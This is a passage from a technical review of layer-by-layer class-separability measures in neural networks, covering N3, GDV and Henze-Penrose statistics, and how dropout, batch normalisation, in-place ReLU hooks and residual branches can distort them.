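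The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. Let *u* and *v* be the representations of two images as they enter a dropout layer with rate *p*. During training, the layer sets each coordinate to zero with probability *p* and otherwise divides it by 1 − *p*. At *p* = 0.2, the surviving values grow by a factor of 1.25. This keeps the average of each coordinate the same, but the coordinate now varies at random:

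$$\mathrm{Var}(u'_k)=\frac{u_k^2}{1-p}-u_k^2=\frac{p}{1-p}\,u_k^2$$

where *u*′ is the point after dropout. The layer makes separate random choices for each image, so the variances of the two images add up. Summing over all coordinates gives the expected squared distance:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|u'-v'\|^2=\|u-v\|^2+\frac{p}{1-p}\left(\|u\|^2+\|v\|^2\right)$$

At Ho's dropout rate of 0.2, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 0.25, so the squared distance between two points grows on average by a quarter of the sum of their squared distances from the origin. *Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) made the underlying point that dropout can preserve the average input to a unit but not its variance. *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2018) derived the same excess variance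 for a single unit.

Suppose an image of a 4, the nearest other 4 and the nearest 9 all have a squared length of 100. The other 4 is at a squared distance of 10 from the image, and the 9 is at 20. Active dropout adds 50 to each squared distance on average, making them 60 and 70. The squared distance to the 9 was twice the squared distance to the other 4 before dropout, and is only 17 per cent larger after it.

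The other 4 is still closer on average, so the nearest neighbour changes only if the order of the distances does. This can happen in two ways, the first of which is chance. If the points have 120 coordinates of roughly equal size, as many as the third convolution produces, each squared distance typically varies by about six from one random draw to the next. The 9 is then closer than the 4 roughly one time in ten. When many images could be the nearest, a reversal becomes more likely. Reversals are rarer in wider layers, where the random changes partly cancel out.

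The second is a difference in length, because dropout adds less to the distance from a short point than from a long one. If the 9 has a squared length of 40, its expected squared distance is 20 + 25 + 10 = 55, compared with 60 for the other 4, so the 9 is now closer even on average.

Active dropout would also explain why N3 falls after each jump. The next convolution or linear layer adds up many noisy values, and independent errors partly cancel in a sum. Under simplifying assumptions, Li and colleagues show that dropout's effect on the variance of such a sum becomes relatively smaller as the number of inputs grows. The repair that Ho describes may therefore be mostly averaging. It would also make sense for the jumps to shrink over the epochs, because the noise depends on the length of the vectors and so changes fewer neighbours once training has moved the digits further apart relative to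 that length.

### Batch normalisation in two residual networks

Ho then turned to a harder task, CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test photographs in 100 classes. Ho downloaded two trained residual networks, ResNet-20 and ResNet-56. A residual network consists of units that compute a correction to their input and add it to that input. Each unit in these two networks has two convolutions, with batch normalisation after each. ResNet-20 has 9 units and 21 batch-normalisation layers, and ResNet-56 has 27 units and 57 batch-normalisation layers.

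As in LeNet-5, many layers contributed to the fall in N3, but the final layers contributed most. The difference between training and test images was also largest there. Many of the batch-normalisation layers, however, raised N3.

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced the technique to make training faster and more stable. During training, the layer takes a small batch of images and computes the mean and variance of each channel, which in a convolutional network is one filter's map. It uses these to give the channel a mean of zero and a variance of one, then multiplies the result by a learned number γ and adds another learned number β. In evaluation mode, it replaces the batch's statistics with a fixed mean μ and variance σ² estimated during training. Each value *x* then becomes

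$$y=\frac{\gamma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}\,(x-\mu)+\beta$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Since every number except *x* is fixed, this only stretches or shrinks each channel and shifts it. Anyone who knows the fixed numbers can recover *x* from *y*, unless γ is zero. No information about the class is normally lost.

Unlike dropout, batch normalisation can change N3 even in evaluation mode. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, set out which operations preserve distances. A shift leaves all Euclidean distances the same, and scaling every coordinate by the same factor multiplies all distances by that factor, so neither can change which point is nearest. Scaling coordinates by different factors can change the nearest point, so any rise in N3 at a correctly measured batch-normalisation layer must come from differences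 between the channels' scaling factors.

### A reversible change can reverse every neighbour

A four-point example shows how strong this effect can be. Class A has points at (0, 0) and (0, 2), and class B has points at (1, 0.1) and (1, 2.1). Each point is 2 away from the other point in its class but only about 1.005 from the closest point in the other class. Every point's nearest neighbour is therefore in the wrong class, so N3 is 100 per cent.

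Multiplying the second coordinate by 0.1 puts class A at (0, 0) and (0, 0.2), and class B at (1, 0.01) and (1, 0.21). Points in the same class are now 0.2 apart and points in different classes are at least 1 apart, so N3 is zero. A vertical line halfway between the classes separates them before and after the change, and multiplying the second coordinate by ten restores the original points.

Batch normalisation can produce the opposite change, raising the nearest-neighbour error from zero to 100 per cent. In the squeezed points, the first coordinate separates the classes and varies a lot, while the second varies little. If each coordinate is a channel, giving both a variance of one stretches the second much more than the first. The distance within each class is then 1.998 and the distance to the other class is 2.002, so each point's nearest neighbour is still in its own class, but only just.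 If the learned γ is half a per cent larger for the second channel than for the first, all four nearest neighbours are in the wrong class.

N3 rises in this example because the class difference is in the channel with the largest variance. If it were in the channel with the smallest variance, equalising the channels would make N3 fall or stay low. Batch normalisation therefore has no built-in tendency to raise N3, and the rises in Ho's networks depend on how the variance was distributed before each layer.

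The rise also depends on how the network is divided into layers. Batch normalisation with fixed statistics can be merged into the convolution before it by multiplying each filter's weights by that channel's scaling factor and adjusting the filter's bias. The merged network gives the same output for every image but has no separate batch-normalisation layer, so the same change in N3 would appear at the convolution.

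Other measures would give a different curve. Stretching a coordinate doesn't change the Fisher ratio F1, so F1 is the same before and after batch normalisation in evaluation mode. The lowest error a linear classifier can reach is also the same, because dividing the classifier's weights by the scaling factors cancels the stretching.

The rise in N3 is still meaningful. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues that a comparison of representations should ignore rotations and uniform scaling but not every reversible linear change. One reason, as Klabunde and colleagues explain, is that training itself responds to such changes. Another is that an index that ignores all of them treats nearly any two representations as equivalent when there are more dimensions than points. Ho's test set meets that condition, since the first ResNet layers produce 16,384 numbers for each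 of 10,000 images. N3 has the recommended properties, and its rise shows that proximity has become a worse guide to the label. But the next layer doesn't classify by proximity, so its task may be no harder than before.

There is also evidence that networks with batch normalisation end up with tighter classes. Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025), in *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, trained networks with and without it, using four random seeds for each version. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and VGG-16, with 13 convolutions, for CIFAR-10. They measured the classes with the Davies–Bouldin index:

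$$DBI=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\max_{j\neq i}\frac{s_i+s_j}{d_{ij}}$$

Here *C* is the number of classes, *s<sub>i</sub>* is the spread of class *i*, and *d<sub>ij</sub>* is the distance between the centres of classes *i* and *j*. The index measures how much each class overlaps with the class closest to it by this measure, so lower values mean better separation. The networks with batch normalisation generally had the lower index, except at layers 11 and 12 of VGG-16. Potgieter and colleagues show VGG-16 only from layer 6 onwards, because the earlier layers varied too much between seeds. VGG-16 was also more accurate on new CIFAR-10 images with batch normalisation (86.0 per cent) than without it (79.4 per cent).

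This does not contradict Ho, because Potgieter and colleagues compared different networks, while Ho compared the entry and exit of a layer within the same network. A single rescaling step can raise N3 even if training with such steps leads to better-separated classes. Potgieter and colleagues also used a different procedure from Ho. They recorded values after ReLU, averaged each map into one number, scaled every image's vector to the same length and used only training images. Their VGG-16 networks with batch normalisation had a learning rate ten times higher, which may explain part of the difference.

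### When the mode affects batch normalisation

If dropout was active in LeNet-5 because the whole network was in training mode, the same mistake in the ResNets would have made batch normalisation use statistics from the current batch. As Ioffe and Szegedy note, the result for one image then depends on the other images in its batch. Two images from different batches would be rescaled slightly differently before Ho compared them, which adds noise to their distance. With large batches the noise would be small. With one image at a time, the layer would standardise each channel by that image's own mean and variance, which can erase information about overall brightness or contrast. There is no direct evidence that this happened.

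Networks that use both techniques have a further complication, even in the correct mode. Batch normalisation estimates its fixed variances while dropout is active, but dropout is off during evaluation. Li and colleagues give the ratio between the variance that then arrives and the variance that the layer expects. For a unit with mean *c* and variance *v* directly after a dropout layer, it is

$$\frac{v}{\dfrac{c^2+v}{1-p}-c^2}$$

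At a dropout rate of 0.2, the ratio is 0.8 if the mean is zero and 0.67 if *c*² equals *v*. Channels with different means therefore have different scales, which can change N3. Hendrycks and Gimpel corrected the mismatch by re-estimating the variances with dropout off, and their networks became more accurate. Ho's ResNets have no dropout layers within their units, so the mismatch can't explain the rises in those networks. It would matter in a layer curve for a network with both dropout and batch normalisation.

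### Values that a later layer overwrites

The software can also store the wrong values. Ho saved each layer's output with PyTorch's forward hooks. Unless the user copies it, the saved output shares memory with the network, and some layers overwrite that memory to save space. PyTorch calls these layers "in-place", and every ReLU in Ho's two ResNets is one. An in-place ReLU directly after batch normalisation replaces all the negative values in the saved batch-normalisation output with zeros.

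In the PyTorch forum thread *Forward hooks on sequential nodes giving same output*, a user ran into this problem with the same sequence of layers in evaluation mode. The recorded output of batch normalisation contained no negative numbers and matched the ReLU output exactly, but calculating the normalisation by hand showed that there should have been negative values. The thread *Pretrained VGG* describes the same fault in a downloaded image network. The user who posted it fixed the fault by replacing each in-place ReLU with an ordinary one.

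The mistake would make N3 appear to rise at batch normalisation and stay constant at the ReLU, even if the ReLU had caused the whole rise. This matters because the ReLU is not reversible. It turns both (−1, 3) and (−5, 3) into (0, 3), so it can merge points from different classes.

Ten of the 21 batch-normalisation layers in ResNet-20, and 28 of the 57 in ResNet-56, come directly before an in-place ReLU, which overwrites their output. The others come before the addition at the end of a unit, which normally writes its result to new memory. If N3 rose only at the layers before an in-place ReLU, overwriting would be the likely cause. F1 provides another test, since it should be exactly the same before and after batch normalisation in evaluation mode. Overwriting can't explain the jumps in LeNet-5, whose tanh layers don't work in-place in Ho's code.

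### Measuring only the correction

The last problem is that a measurement inside a residual unit can leave out the input carried by the skip connection. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) summarises a unit as turning *x* into *x* + *r*(*x*). The convolutions and most of the batch-normalisation layers are on the branch that computes the correction *r*(*x*), while the skip connection carries *x* separately until the unit adds the two. A hook on the branch records only *r*(*x*), but the next unit receives the sum.

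Suppose the skip connection carries 0 for every image of class A and 10 for every image of class B, and the branch adds a number between −1 and 1 that is unrelated to the class. N3 is then about 50 per cent on the branch and zero after the addition. A curve that includes both places would show class separability disappearing and then returning, although the classes were separated on the skip connection throughout.

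The correction can be small compared with the input. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced residual networks, reports that their layers generally have smaller outputs than layers in comparable networks without skip connections. *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (2020) found that, before training, the variance at unit ℓ was roughly ℓ on the skip connection and about one at the end of the branch. At the ninth unit, the branch would supply only about a tenth of the variance in the sum. The exact share will differ in Ho's networks, which are trained and use batch normalisation on two of their skip connections.

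N3 computed on the branch also does not measure the size of the correction. Multiplying the branch's output by 100 would leave its nearest neighbours unchanged but could completely change which points are close together after the addition.

All but three of the batch-normalisation layers in each ResNet are on such a branch. Of those three, two are on skip connections and one comes before the first unit. Nearly all the rises that Ho reports at these layers must therefore be in the complexity of corrections, not of the full representation that the next unit receives. Ho also saw local patterns that followed the block structure of the ResNets, which could result from alternating between measurements of corrections and sums. It is unknown whether overwriting or branch measurement produced any of the published rises. Copying every saved output and adding a measurement after each addition would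 rule out both, and *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* already includes measurements at these points in the larger ResNet-50.

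## Distances within and between classes in fully connected networks

In a fully connected network without skip connections, each layer receives only the previous layer's output. Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2019), in *How deep is deep enough?*, plotted class separability layer by layer for such networks. They used their own measure, the generalized discrimination value (GDV), which is the mean distance within classes minus the mean distance between classes, so lower values mean better separation. Unlike N3, which uses only the label of each point's nearest neighbour, the GDV uses the distances between all pairs of points.

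### How to compute the GDV

The first step puts all units on the same scale. If unit *k* has mean μ<sub>k</sub> and standard deviation σ<sub>k</sub> over all the points, each of its values *x<sub>k</sub>* becomes

$$s_k=\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{x_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

The second step takes the Euclidean distances between the rescaled points. For each class *i*, $\bar d_i$ is the average distance between two points of that class, and for each pair of classes, $\bar d_{ij}$ is the average distance from a point of one to a point of the other. With *C* classes and *D* units,

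$$GDV=\frac{1}{\sqrt{D}}\left[\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\bar d_i-\frac{2}{C(C-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bar d_{ij}\right]$$

One of the preprint's test cases has two round clusters in a plane, centred at (0, 0) and (1, 1), with a standard deviation of 0.2 in each direction. Over both clusters together, each coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.54, so after rescaling the centres are 1.31 apart. The average distance between two points is then about 0.33 if they are in the same cluster and 1.34 if they are in different ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives −1.01, and dividing by √2 gives −0.71. Schilling and colleagues report −0.72 for their random sample, and −0.14 when the standard deviation is 1 and the clusters overlap heavily.

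Shifting a unit's values or multiplying them by a constant does not change the GDV, because the first step of the GDV calculation undoes it. Batch normalisation in evaluation mode only shifts and scales each unit's values, so it leaves the GDV unchanged. A correctly measured GDV curve therefore could not show the rises that Ho found with N3 at batch normalisation layers. The GDV also depends much less than N3 on the number of points, since the average distance hardly changes as a sample grows.

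### Three phases in 15-layer networks

Schilling and colleagues trained networks with 15 fully connected layers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and computed the GDV at every layer on the test images. In one version every layer had 256 units, and in the other the width shrank by ten units per layer, from 256 to 116.

They divide the curves into up to three phases. The GDV first stays flat or rises, then falls rapidly, and finally levels off or falls more slowly.

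| Dataset | Layers in the flat or rising phase | Layers in the rapid fall | GDV at the end of the rapid fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 5 | about −0.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2 | 5 | about −0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 5 | about −0.1 |

The first phase is longer for harder datasets, but the rapid fall takes five layers for all of them. On CIFAR-10 the GDV is still falling slowly at layer 15, and a two-dimensional projection of that layer shows the classes overlapping almost as much as in the raw pixels. Schilling and colleagues propose ending a network where the rapid fall ends, which would mean five, seven and ten layers. However, FAU's *Insights into the black box of artificial intelligence* (2021), a statement from the lead researchers' university, gives best depths of four, eight and 15.

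The two versions had nearly identical curves, so halving the width by the last layer made little difference. The exception was that training failed altogether in two of ten runs on MNIST with shrinking layers. Schilling, Maier and colleagues (2021) report in *Quantifying the separability of data classes in neural networks*, the journal version of the work, that each layer's GDV at the end of training is highly reproducible whatever the starting weights. The two failures suggest that this holds only when training succeeds.

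Test accuracy was higher when the GDV in the last layer was lower. Most of the evidence comes from differences between the three datasets, so it doesn't show that the GDV can rank two good networks for the same dataset.

### One curve for four depths

Schilling and colleagues compared networks of 3, 7, 11 and 15 layers on CIFAR-10 and found that class separability followed the same curve from layer to layer in all four, which they call a "master curve". The third layer therefore separated the classes as much in the short networks as in the long ones, although one might expect it to do more in a short network because training passes its corrections backwards from the output. They suggest that each dataset has only one best sequence of transformations, and that a shorter network completes less of it.

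The four networks provide less evidence for this than it seems. If the flat or rising phase lasts five layers, the 3-layer network ends before the rapid fall begins and the 7-layer network covers only two layers of it, so only the two deepest networks can be compared over the whole fall. Very different arrangements of points can also have the same GDV, so matching curves do not show that the networks transform the data in the same way. A direct test would compare how two networks arrange the same images, for example by checking whether images that are close together at layer 8 of one are also close together at layer 8 of the other.

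The 3-layer network also makes it unclear whether a fall in GDV matters for classification. Training adjusted all of its layers to produce the right labels, yet its GDV did not begin to fall. If it is about as accurate as the 15-layer network, the long fall in GDV contributes little to classification, but if it is much less accurate, the fall probably reflects something useful. A plot of accuracy against depth would show which is the case.

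### The lowest possible value

Schilling and colleagues describe the GDV as 0 for randomly shuffled labels and −1 for perfect separation, whatever the number of classes. But if the classes are equally large, the GDV can reach −1 only when there are two classes.

After the first step of the calculation, every unit has a variance of 1/4. The average squared difference between two randomly chosen values is twice the variance, or 1/2, so over *D* units the average squared distance between two points is *D*/2. With *C* equally large classes, a share (*C* − 1)/*C* of all pairs joins different classes. Even if all distances within classes are zero, the average squared distance between classes can't exceed

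$$\frac{D/2}{(C-1)/C}=\frac{D\,C}{2(C-1)}$$

An average distance is never larger than the square root of the average squared distance. Taking the root and dividing by √*D* therefore gives

$$GDV\;\ge\;-\sqrt{\frac{C}{2(C-1)}}$$

The lower limit is −1 for two classes, −0.816 for four and −0.745 for ten, and it approaches −0.707 as the number of classes grows. A perfect ten-class output, with 1 for the right class and 0 for the other nine, reaches the ten-class limit. The MNIST networks, at −0.4, were more than halfway to that limit.

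The formula in the journal version leads to the same result. *Classification at the accuracy limit* (Metzner, Schilling and colleagues, 2022) cites that version and writes out the formula, which is identical to the preprint's. Both texts also state that the GDV of two bell-shaped clusters is −1 when the distance between them is twice their standard deviation. This is true only if the standard deviation is that of the whole dataset and the clusters have shrunk to points. For two clusters on a line with centres two within-cluster standard deviations apart, the formula gives about −0.34.

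Unequal classes shift the limit in the other direction. If one of two classes contains a share *p* of the points, the same argument gives a minimum of −1/(2√(*p*(1 − *p*))), which is −1.67 when one class has 90 per cent of the points. The GDV weights classes equally when averaging distances, but large classes have more influence on the means and standard deviations in the first step. The preprint's claim that the GDV is independent of class size therefore holds only when all classes grow in proportion.

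Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, compared 700 ordinary texts with 300 simple calculations. In the language model Gemma 2, a linear classifier told the two groups apart with 100 per cent accuracy at every layer after the first embedding. Because accuracy was the same at all those layers, Kisako and colleagues also used the GDV to measure how far apart the groups were. For groups of these sizes, the limit of the GDV is −1.09. The GDV is useful here because distances can still change after the classification error has reached zero.

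### Units unrelated to the class

Dividing by √*D* should make layers of different widths comparable. To demonstrate this, Schilling and colleagues placed their two clusters in spaces with up to about 1,000 dimensions, and the GDV barely changed. But in the three-dimensional example, the third coordinate was a copy of the second. Copying every unit doubles *D* and the squared distances, so the two effects cancel. Adding units unrelated to the class has a different effect.

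Take a single unit that is 0 for one class and 1 for the other, with equally many points in each. Its GDV is −1. Now add 99 units of random noise. In each noise unit, the average squared difference between two points is 1/2, which makes 49.5 in total. Two points of the same class are therefore about √49.5 = 7.04 apart. The original unit adds exactly 1 to the squared distance between points of different classes, so these are about √50.5 = 7.11 apart. The GDV is then

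$$\frac{7.04-7.11}{\sqrt{100}}\approx-0.007$$

A classifier that looks only at the first unit still makes no mistakes. If a share *f* of a large number of units separates the two classes perfectly and the rest are noise, the same calculation gives

$$GDV\approx\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{2}}-\sqrt{\frac{1+f}{2}}$$

| Share of units that separate the classes | GDV |
|---|---|
| All | −1 |
| Half | −0.37 |
| One in ten | −0.07 |
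| One in 100 | −0.007 |

The classes are perfectly separable in every row. The GDV can even indicate better separation for a harder arrangement. If four tight clusters sit at the corners of a square, with opposite corners in the same class, no straight line can separate the classes. Yet their GDV is −0.21, far lower than the −0.007 of the easy problem with 99 noise units.

Unlike the GDV, a classifier can learn to give irrelevant units no weight. Metzner and colleagues note that the classifiers in their experiments ignored uninformative features. A GDV near zero can therefore mean either that the classes are mixed or that a few units separate them well while the others vary for unrelated reasons.

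In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, Liu and Wu (2026) passed 800 sentences from fiction through BERT, a language model with 12 layers that represents each token by 768 numbers. There were 200 sentences for each of four grammatical constructions, such as "She gave him a book" and "He fought his way to the top". The GDV was best in layer 4, at about −0.072, less than a tenth of the −0.816 possible with four classes. Yet linear classifiers identified the construction in over 90 per cent of held-out sentences from layer 2 onwards, compared with 25 per cent by chance. Their accuracy had already levelled off at layer 2, although Liu and Wu call layer 4 the point of optimal linear separability.

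Standardising each unit also gives rare values a large influence. If a pixel is black in one image out of 1,000 and white in all the others, then after rescaling that pixel alone adds about 250 to the squared distance between this image and any other. The average squared distance between two MNIST images, over all 784 pixels, is only 392. This may explain why MNIST appears harder than Fashion-MNIST in the raw data, although MNIST's curve has no flat phase and falls further. Schilling and colleagues treat the GDV at the input as a measure of a dataset's difficulty and report about −0.15 for Fashion-MNIST, while Metzner and colleagues measured −0.061 for MNIST. Many pixels near the edge of an MNIST image are blank in almost every image, so the few exceptions could dominate the distances. Units that rarely switch on could have the same effect in hidden layers.

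Finally, the GDV, like F1, can change when the points rotate. Suppose one unit is −1 for the first class and +1 for the second, while another contains only noise. The GDV is −0.45 at any noise strength, because the first step gives both units the same variance. After a 45-degree rotation mixes the two units, the GDV falls to −0.94 if the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and rises to −0.02 if the standard deviation is 10. A layer can therefore produce a large fall or rise in the GDV just by changing which units carry the class difference.

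### Whether the early rise is preparation

Schilling and colleagues call the flat or rising phase an "energy barrier". They suggest that complex images need preparatory transformations that merge and recombine the classes before later layers separate them. In the journal abstract, they make the stronger claim that classifying highly complex data "requires a temporal reduction of class separability". But the experiments only show that trained networks have such a phase, not that they need it.

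Useful layers can raise the GDV. For example, the four clusters on the square have a GDV of −0.21. A few layers could turn them into a representation with 100 units, where one unit is positive for one class and negative for the other, and the remaining 99 magnify tiny differences between points in the same cluster. The GDV would rise to about −0.007, but the next layer could separate the classes with a single threshold. The layers would have improved linear separability, so "reduction of class separability" would describe the change in the GDV better than the change in the representation.

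A less interesting explanation is that the early layers mix their inputs almost at random. A control by Schilling and colleagues supports this. They generated 10,000 artificial datasets, each with two to ten classes in two to ten dimensions, and passed each through a random linear map. The average GDV was −0.115 beforehand. The maps changed the GDV by up to about 0.1 in either direction and raised it by 0.008 on average. With a logistic function (an S-shaped activation function) applied after the map, the average rise was 0.011. Maps that doubled the number of dimensions gave similar results. They conclude that improving separation generally requires well-chosen weights.

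The rise on CIFAR-10 is also small. Its raw pixels have a GDV of about −0.03, so even a rise to zero over five layers would average 0.006 per layer, less than the average rise from a random map. The comparison is rough because photographs have thousands of correlated pixels, while the artificial clusters had at most ten dimensions. Still, a rise this small is weak evidence of learned preparation.

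In one case in the control, the GDV fell without any training. Multiplying every coordinate by ten and then applying the logistic function lowered it by 0.031 on average, about 27 per cent of the starting value. This operation treats each coordinate separately and uses no labels, so an activation function alone can account for part of a fall in the GDV.

Showing that the early layers prepare the data would require changing them and measuring the effect on accuracy. One could train a new ten-layer network on the frozen output of layer 5, and compare it with identical networks trained on the raw pixels and on the output of five random layers. If the first network learns best, the trained layers did something useful despite the worse GDV. To test whether the rise in GDV is necessary, one could penalise any increase in GDV during training. If the network is just as accurate without the rise,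 the rise is not required. If accuracy drops, the penalty might have interfered with training in some other way, so a penalty of similar strength on later layers would be a useful comparison.

In a related intervention, *Hidden Classification Layers* (2023) adds classification layers inside a network during training, aiming to make the classes easier to separate in the hidden layers, and compares the GDV at each layer with that of an ordinary network. Kisako and colleagues likewise say that linking the arrangement of points to a model's abilities would take causal tests, such as an intervention that damages one ability and leaves the other intact.

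### A large image network tested on unfamiliar classes

Schilling and colleagues also measured ResNet-50, a residual network trained on ImageNet, using object photographs from the Caltech-101 dataset. The classes differ from those in ImageNet, so this tests whether the network separates categories that it did not learn. They focused on the points where the skip connection and the branch meet, which avoids measuring only the branch's correction.

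The software divides the network into 175 hidden layers, but the GDV did not start to fall rapidly in them. It dropped sharply at the fully connected layer just before the end, then rose again at the softmax. Schilling and colleagues attribute the lack of a rapid fall in the hidden layers to the complexity of the images and the mismatch between the two sets of classes. Testing the same network on new ImageNet images would show how much of the effect is due to the mismatch.

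They attribute the late drop to the fully connected layer, which combines features from different parts of the image. Irrelevant units could also help explain it, since most values in a convolutional layer reveal little about the class when objects appear in different places. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* avoids this problem by averaging each channel of ResNet152 over all positions before fitting a linear probe. It reports that the probe's accuracy at telling animals from objects levels off around layer 124, well before the output. That task is easier and the network is different, but computing the GDV on averaged channels of ResNet-50 might well show an earlier drop.

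Softmax keeps the scores in the same order and so does not change any image's predicted class. The rise at the softmax therefore cannot mean that the network's predictions got worse. Softmax also pushes most of the 1,000 outputs close to zero for most images, and standardising then enlarges the rare exceptions. Schilling and colleagues use this rise to argue against measuring accuracy with an added classification layer, because they believe such a layer distorts the representation.

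### Falling GDV without labels

Schilling and colleagues trained the last network, a deep belief network, on MNIST without class labels. A deep belief network is a stack of layers in which each layer learns to reproduce the patterns in the layer below. They trained it one layer at a time with contrastive divergence, which compares the data with the network's reconstruction and adjusts the weights to make the two more alike.

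The GDV fell for about 30 layers, then slowly rose. Layers of constant and decreasing width gave almost the same curve. The GDV started lower and fell more steeply for the digits 0, 1 and 6, which look quite different from one another, than for 4, 7 and 9.

Schilling and colleagues also reconstructed a typical image of each digit from each layer. They set the most active tenth of the units to one and the rest to zero, passed this pattern back to the input, and averaged the results over all test images of the digit. The reconstructions became clearer up to about layer 30 and then blurrier, in line with the GDV. They suspect that the later layers generalise too far and start to merge different digits, and note in support that the final rise in the GDV disappears when the network processes only a subset of the digits.

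A falling GDV therefore does not by itself show that a layer has learned the classes. Images of the same digit resemble one another, so a layer that keeps the main patterns and drops the details can place them close together even if the network was never trained on labels. Metzner and colleagues measured the size of this effect by comparing two networks with the same layer widths, a classifier trained on MNIST digits and an autoencoder trained to compress and reconstruct them.

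| Layer | Units | GDV, trained with labels | GDV, trained without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 784 | −0.061 | −0.061 |
| First hidden | 128 | −0.174 | −0.115 |
| Second hidden | 64 | −0.250 | −0.122 |
| Third hidden | 16 | −0.300 | −0.137 |

The GDV fell by 0.076 in the network trained without labels and by 0.239 in the one trained with them, so compression alone produced a fall about a third as large. The difference in GDV between the two networks grew from 0.059 at the first hidden layer to 0.163 at the third.

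The result depends on whether the labels match groups that already exist in the data. Metzner and colleagues repeated the comparison on recordings of brain activity during sleep, with the five sleep stages as classes. Training with labels lowered the GDV from −0.035 to −0.181. Training without labels lowered it only to −0.041 in the second hidden layer, and it rose back to −0.036 in the third.

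## Trained networks compared with untrained ones and with random labels

Metzner and colleagues trained their comparison autoencoder without labels, but training still adapted it to the images. A network with random weights shows how the layers affect class separability before any learning. *Characterizing Inter-Layer Functional Mappings of Deep Learning Models* (Waagen, Rainey and colleagues, 2019) compares class separability in such a network with that in trained copies.

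They also used two other controls, shuffled training labels and held-out images, to distinguish memorising from generalising. Shuffling removes the connection between image and label, so a network can fit the labels only by memorising individual images. Held-out images show whether the separation a network has learned extends beyond its training set. The untrained network distinguishes the effect of the architecture from that of learning.

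### The Henze-Penrose statistic

Waagen and colleagues measured separability with the Henze-Penrose (HP) statistic, which uses the same minimum spanning tree as N1. Pool *n* points of one class with *m* points of another, draw the shortest tree that joins them all, and count the links between the classes. If there are *S* of them,

$$HP = 1-\frac{S\,(n+m)}{2nm}$$

For example, suppose ten points lie at positions 1 to 10 on a line, five from each class. The tree joins each point to the next with nine links. If class A is at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and class B has the other positions, the three links 4–5, 5–6 and 6–7 cross between the classes, so HP is 1 − 3 × 10/50 = 0.4. If the points at 5 and 6 swap classes, only one link crosses and HP is 0.8. If the classes alternate along the line, all nine links cross and HP is −0.8.

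The factor (*n* + *m*)/(2*nm*) makes the expected HP exactly zero when labels are random. Any given link then joins different classes with probability 2*nm*/((*n* + *m*)(*n* + *m* − 1)), and the tree has *n* + *m* − 1 links, so the expected number of crossings is 2*nm*/(*n* + *m*), or five in the example. This holds for any arrangement of the points in any number of dimensions, so layers of different widths share the same zero point. At least one link must cross between classes, so the highest possible HP is 0.8 with five points per class and 0.999 with 1,000.

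The statistic also has a connection to classification error. Berisha, Wisler and colleagues (2014), in *Empirically Estimable Classification Bounds Based on a Nonparametric Divergence Measure*, showed that HP approaches a fixed value *D* as the number of points grows, and that *D* limits the lowest error any classifier can reach. For two equally common classes,

$$\frac{1-\sqrt{D}}{2}\;\le\;\text{lowest possible error}\;\le\;\frac{1-D}{2}$$

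| HP | Crossing links with 1,000 points per class | Range for the lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 800 | 28–40% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 15–25% |
| 0.9 | 100 | 2.6–5% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.25–0.5% |

The quantity *D* is an f-divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. A network layer applies the same function to all the points, which can never increase an f-divergence. With unlimited data, HP could therefore only stay level or fall from the input to the output, so a rise in HP on held-out images means, like a fall in N3, that fewer points are enough to tell the classes apart by proximity. The bounds in the table can also be far off in early layers, since a finite sample in thousands of dimensions may give an HP well below *D*.

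HP can also miss an obvious difference between two classes. Suppose the points of class A sit close to the centre of a 300-dimensional space, while class B follows a bell-shaped distribution around the same centre, with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Two B points are typically about 24.5 apart, but each is only about 17.3 from the centre. Nearly every B point therefore links to an A point, and the number of crossings is about *m*. With classes of equal size, HP is then about zero, even though a classifier that uses distance from the centre makes no mistakes.

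The significance test that Friedman and Rafsky built on the same count in 1979 is known to have this weakness. *A weighted edge-count two-sample test for multivariate and object data* (2016) notes that the test detects differences in location well but can miss differences in spread when the tree uses Euclidean distance. According to simulations cited in *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), it may need an "astronomical" sample to detect differences in spread in moderate or high dimensions. A layer that turned such a difference into one in location would raise HP from zero to almost 1, even though the classes were already easy to separate.

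### Three tasks and 45 pairs of classes

Waagen and colleagues trained five copies of the same small convolutional network on each of three tasks: MNIST, CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 with shuffled labels. Near the end, the network has a fully connected layer with 512 outputs, followed by an activation function and a last fully connected layer with ten outputs.

Ten classes form 45 pairs, and each pair has its own HP value at every layer. Waagen and colleagues calculated these values from 10,000 training images and 10,000 validation images, or about 1,000 per class in each set. The equal numbers make the training and validation curves comparable, as in Ho's experiment.

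Waagen and colleagues treat the 45 values as a sample from a distribution of class separations, and use permutation tests to decide whether a layer changes that distribution. The basic test calculates the difference between the average of the 45 values at a layer's entry and the average of the 45 at its exit. It then pools the 90 values, splits them at random into two groups of 45 and recalculates the difference. After many repetitions, the p-value is the share of random splits with a difference at least as large as the real one. They call a change significant if the p-value is below 0.025.

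### What random weights preserve

In the untrained network, the classes stayed separated through every layer except the last dense one, where the number of values per image drops from 512 to ten.

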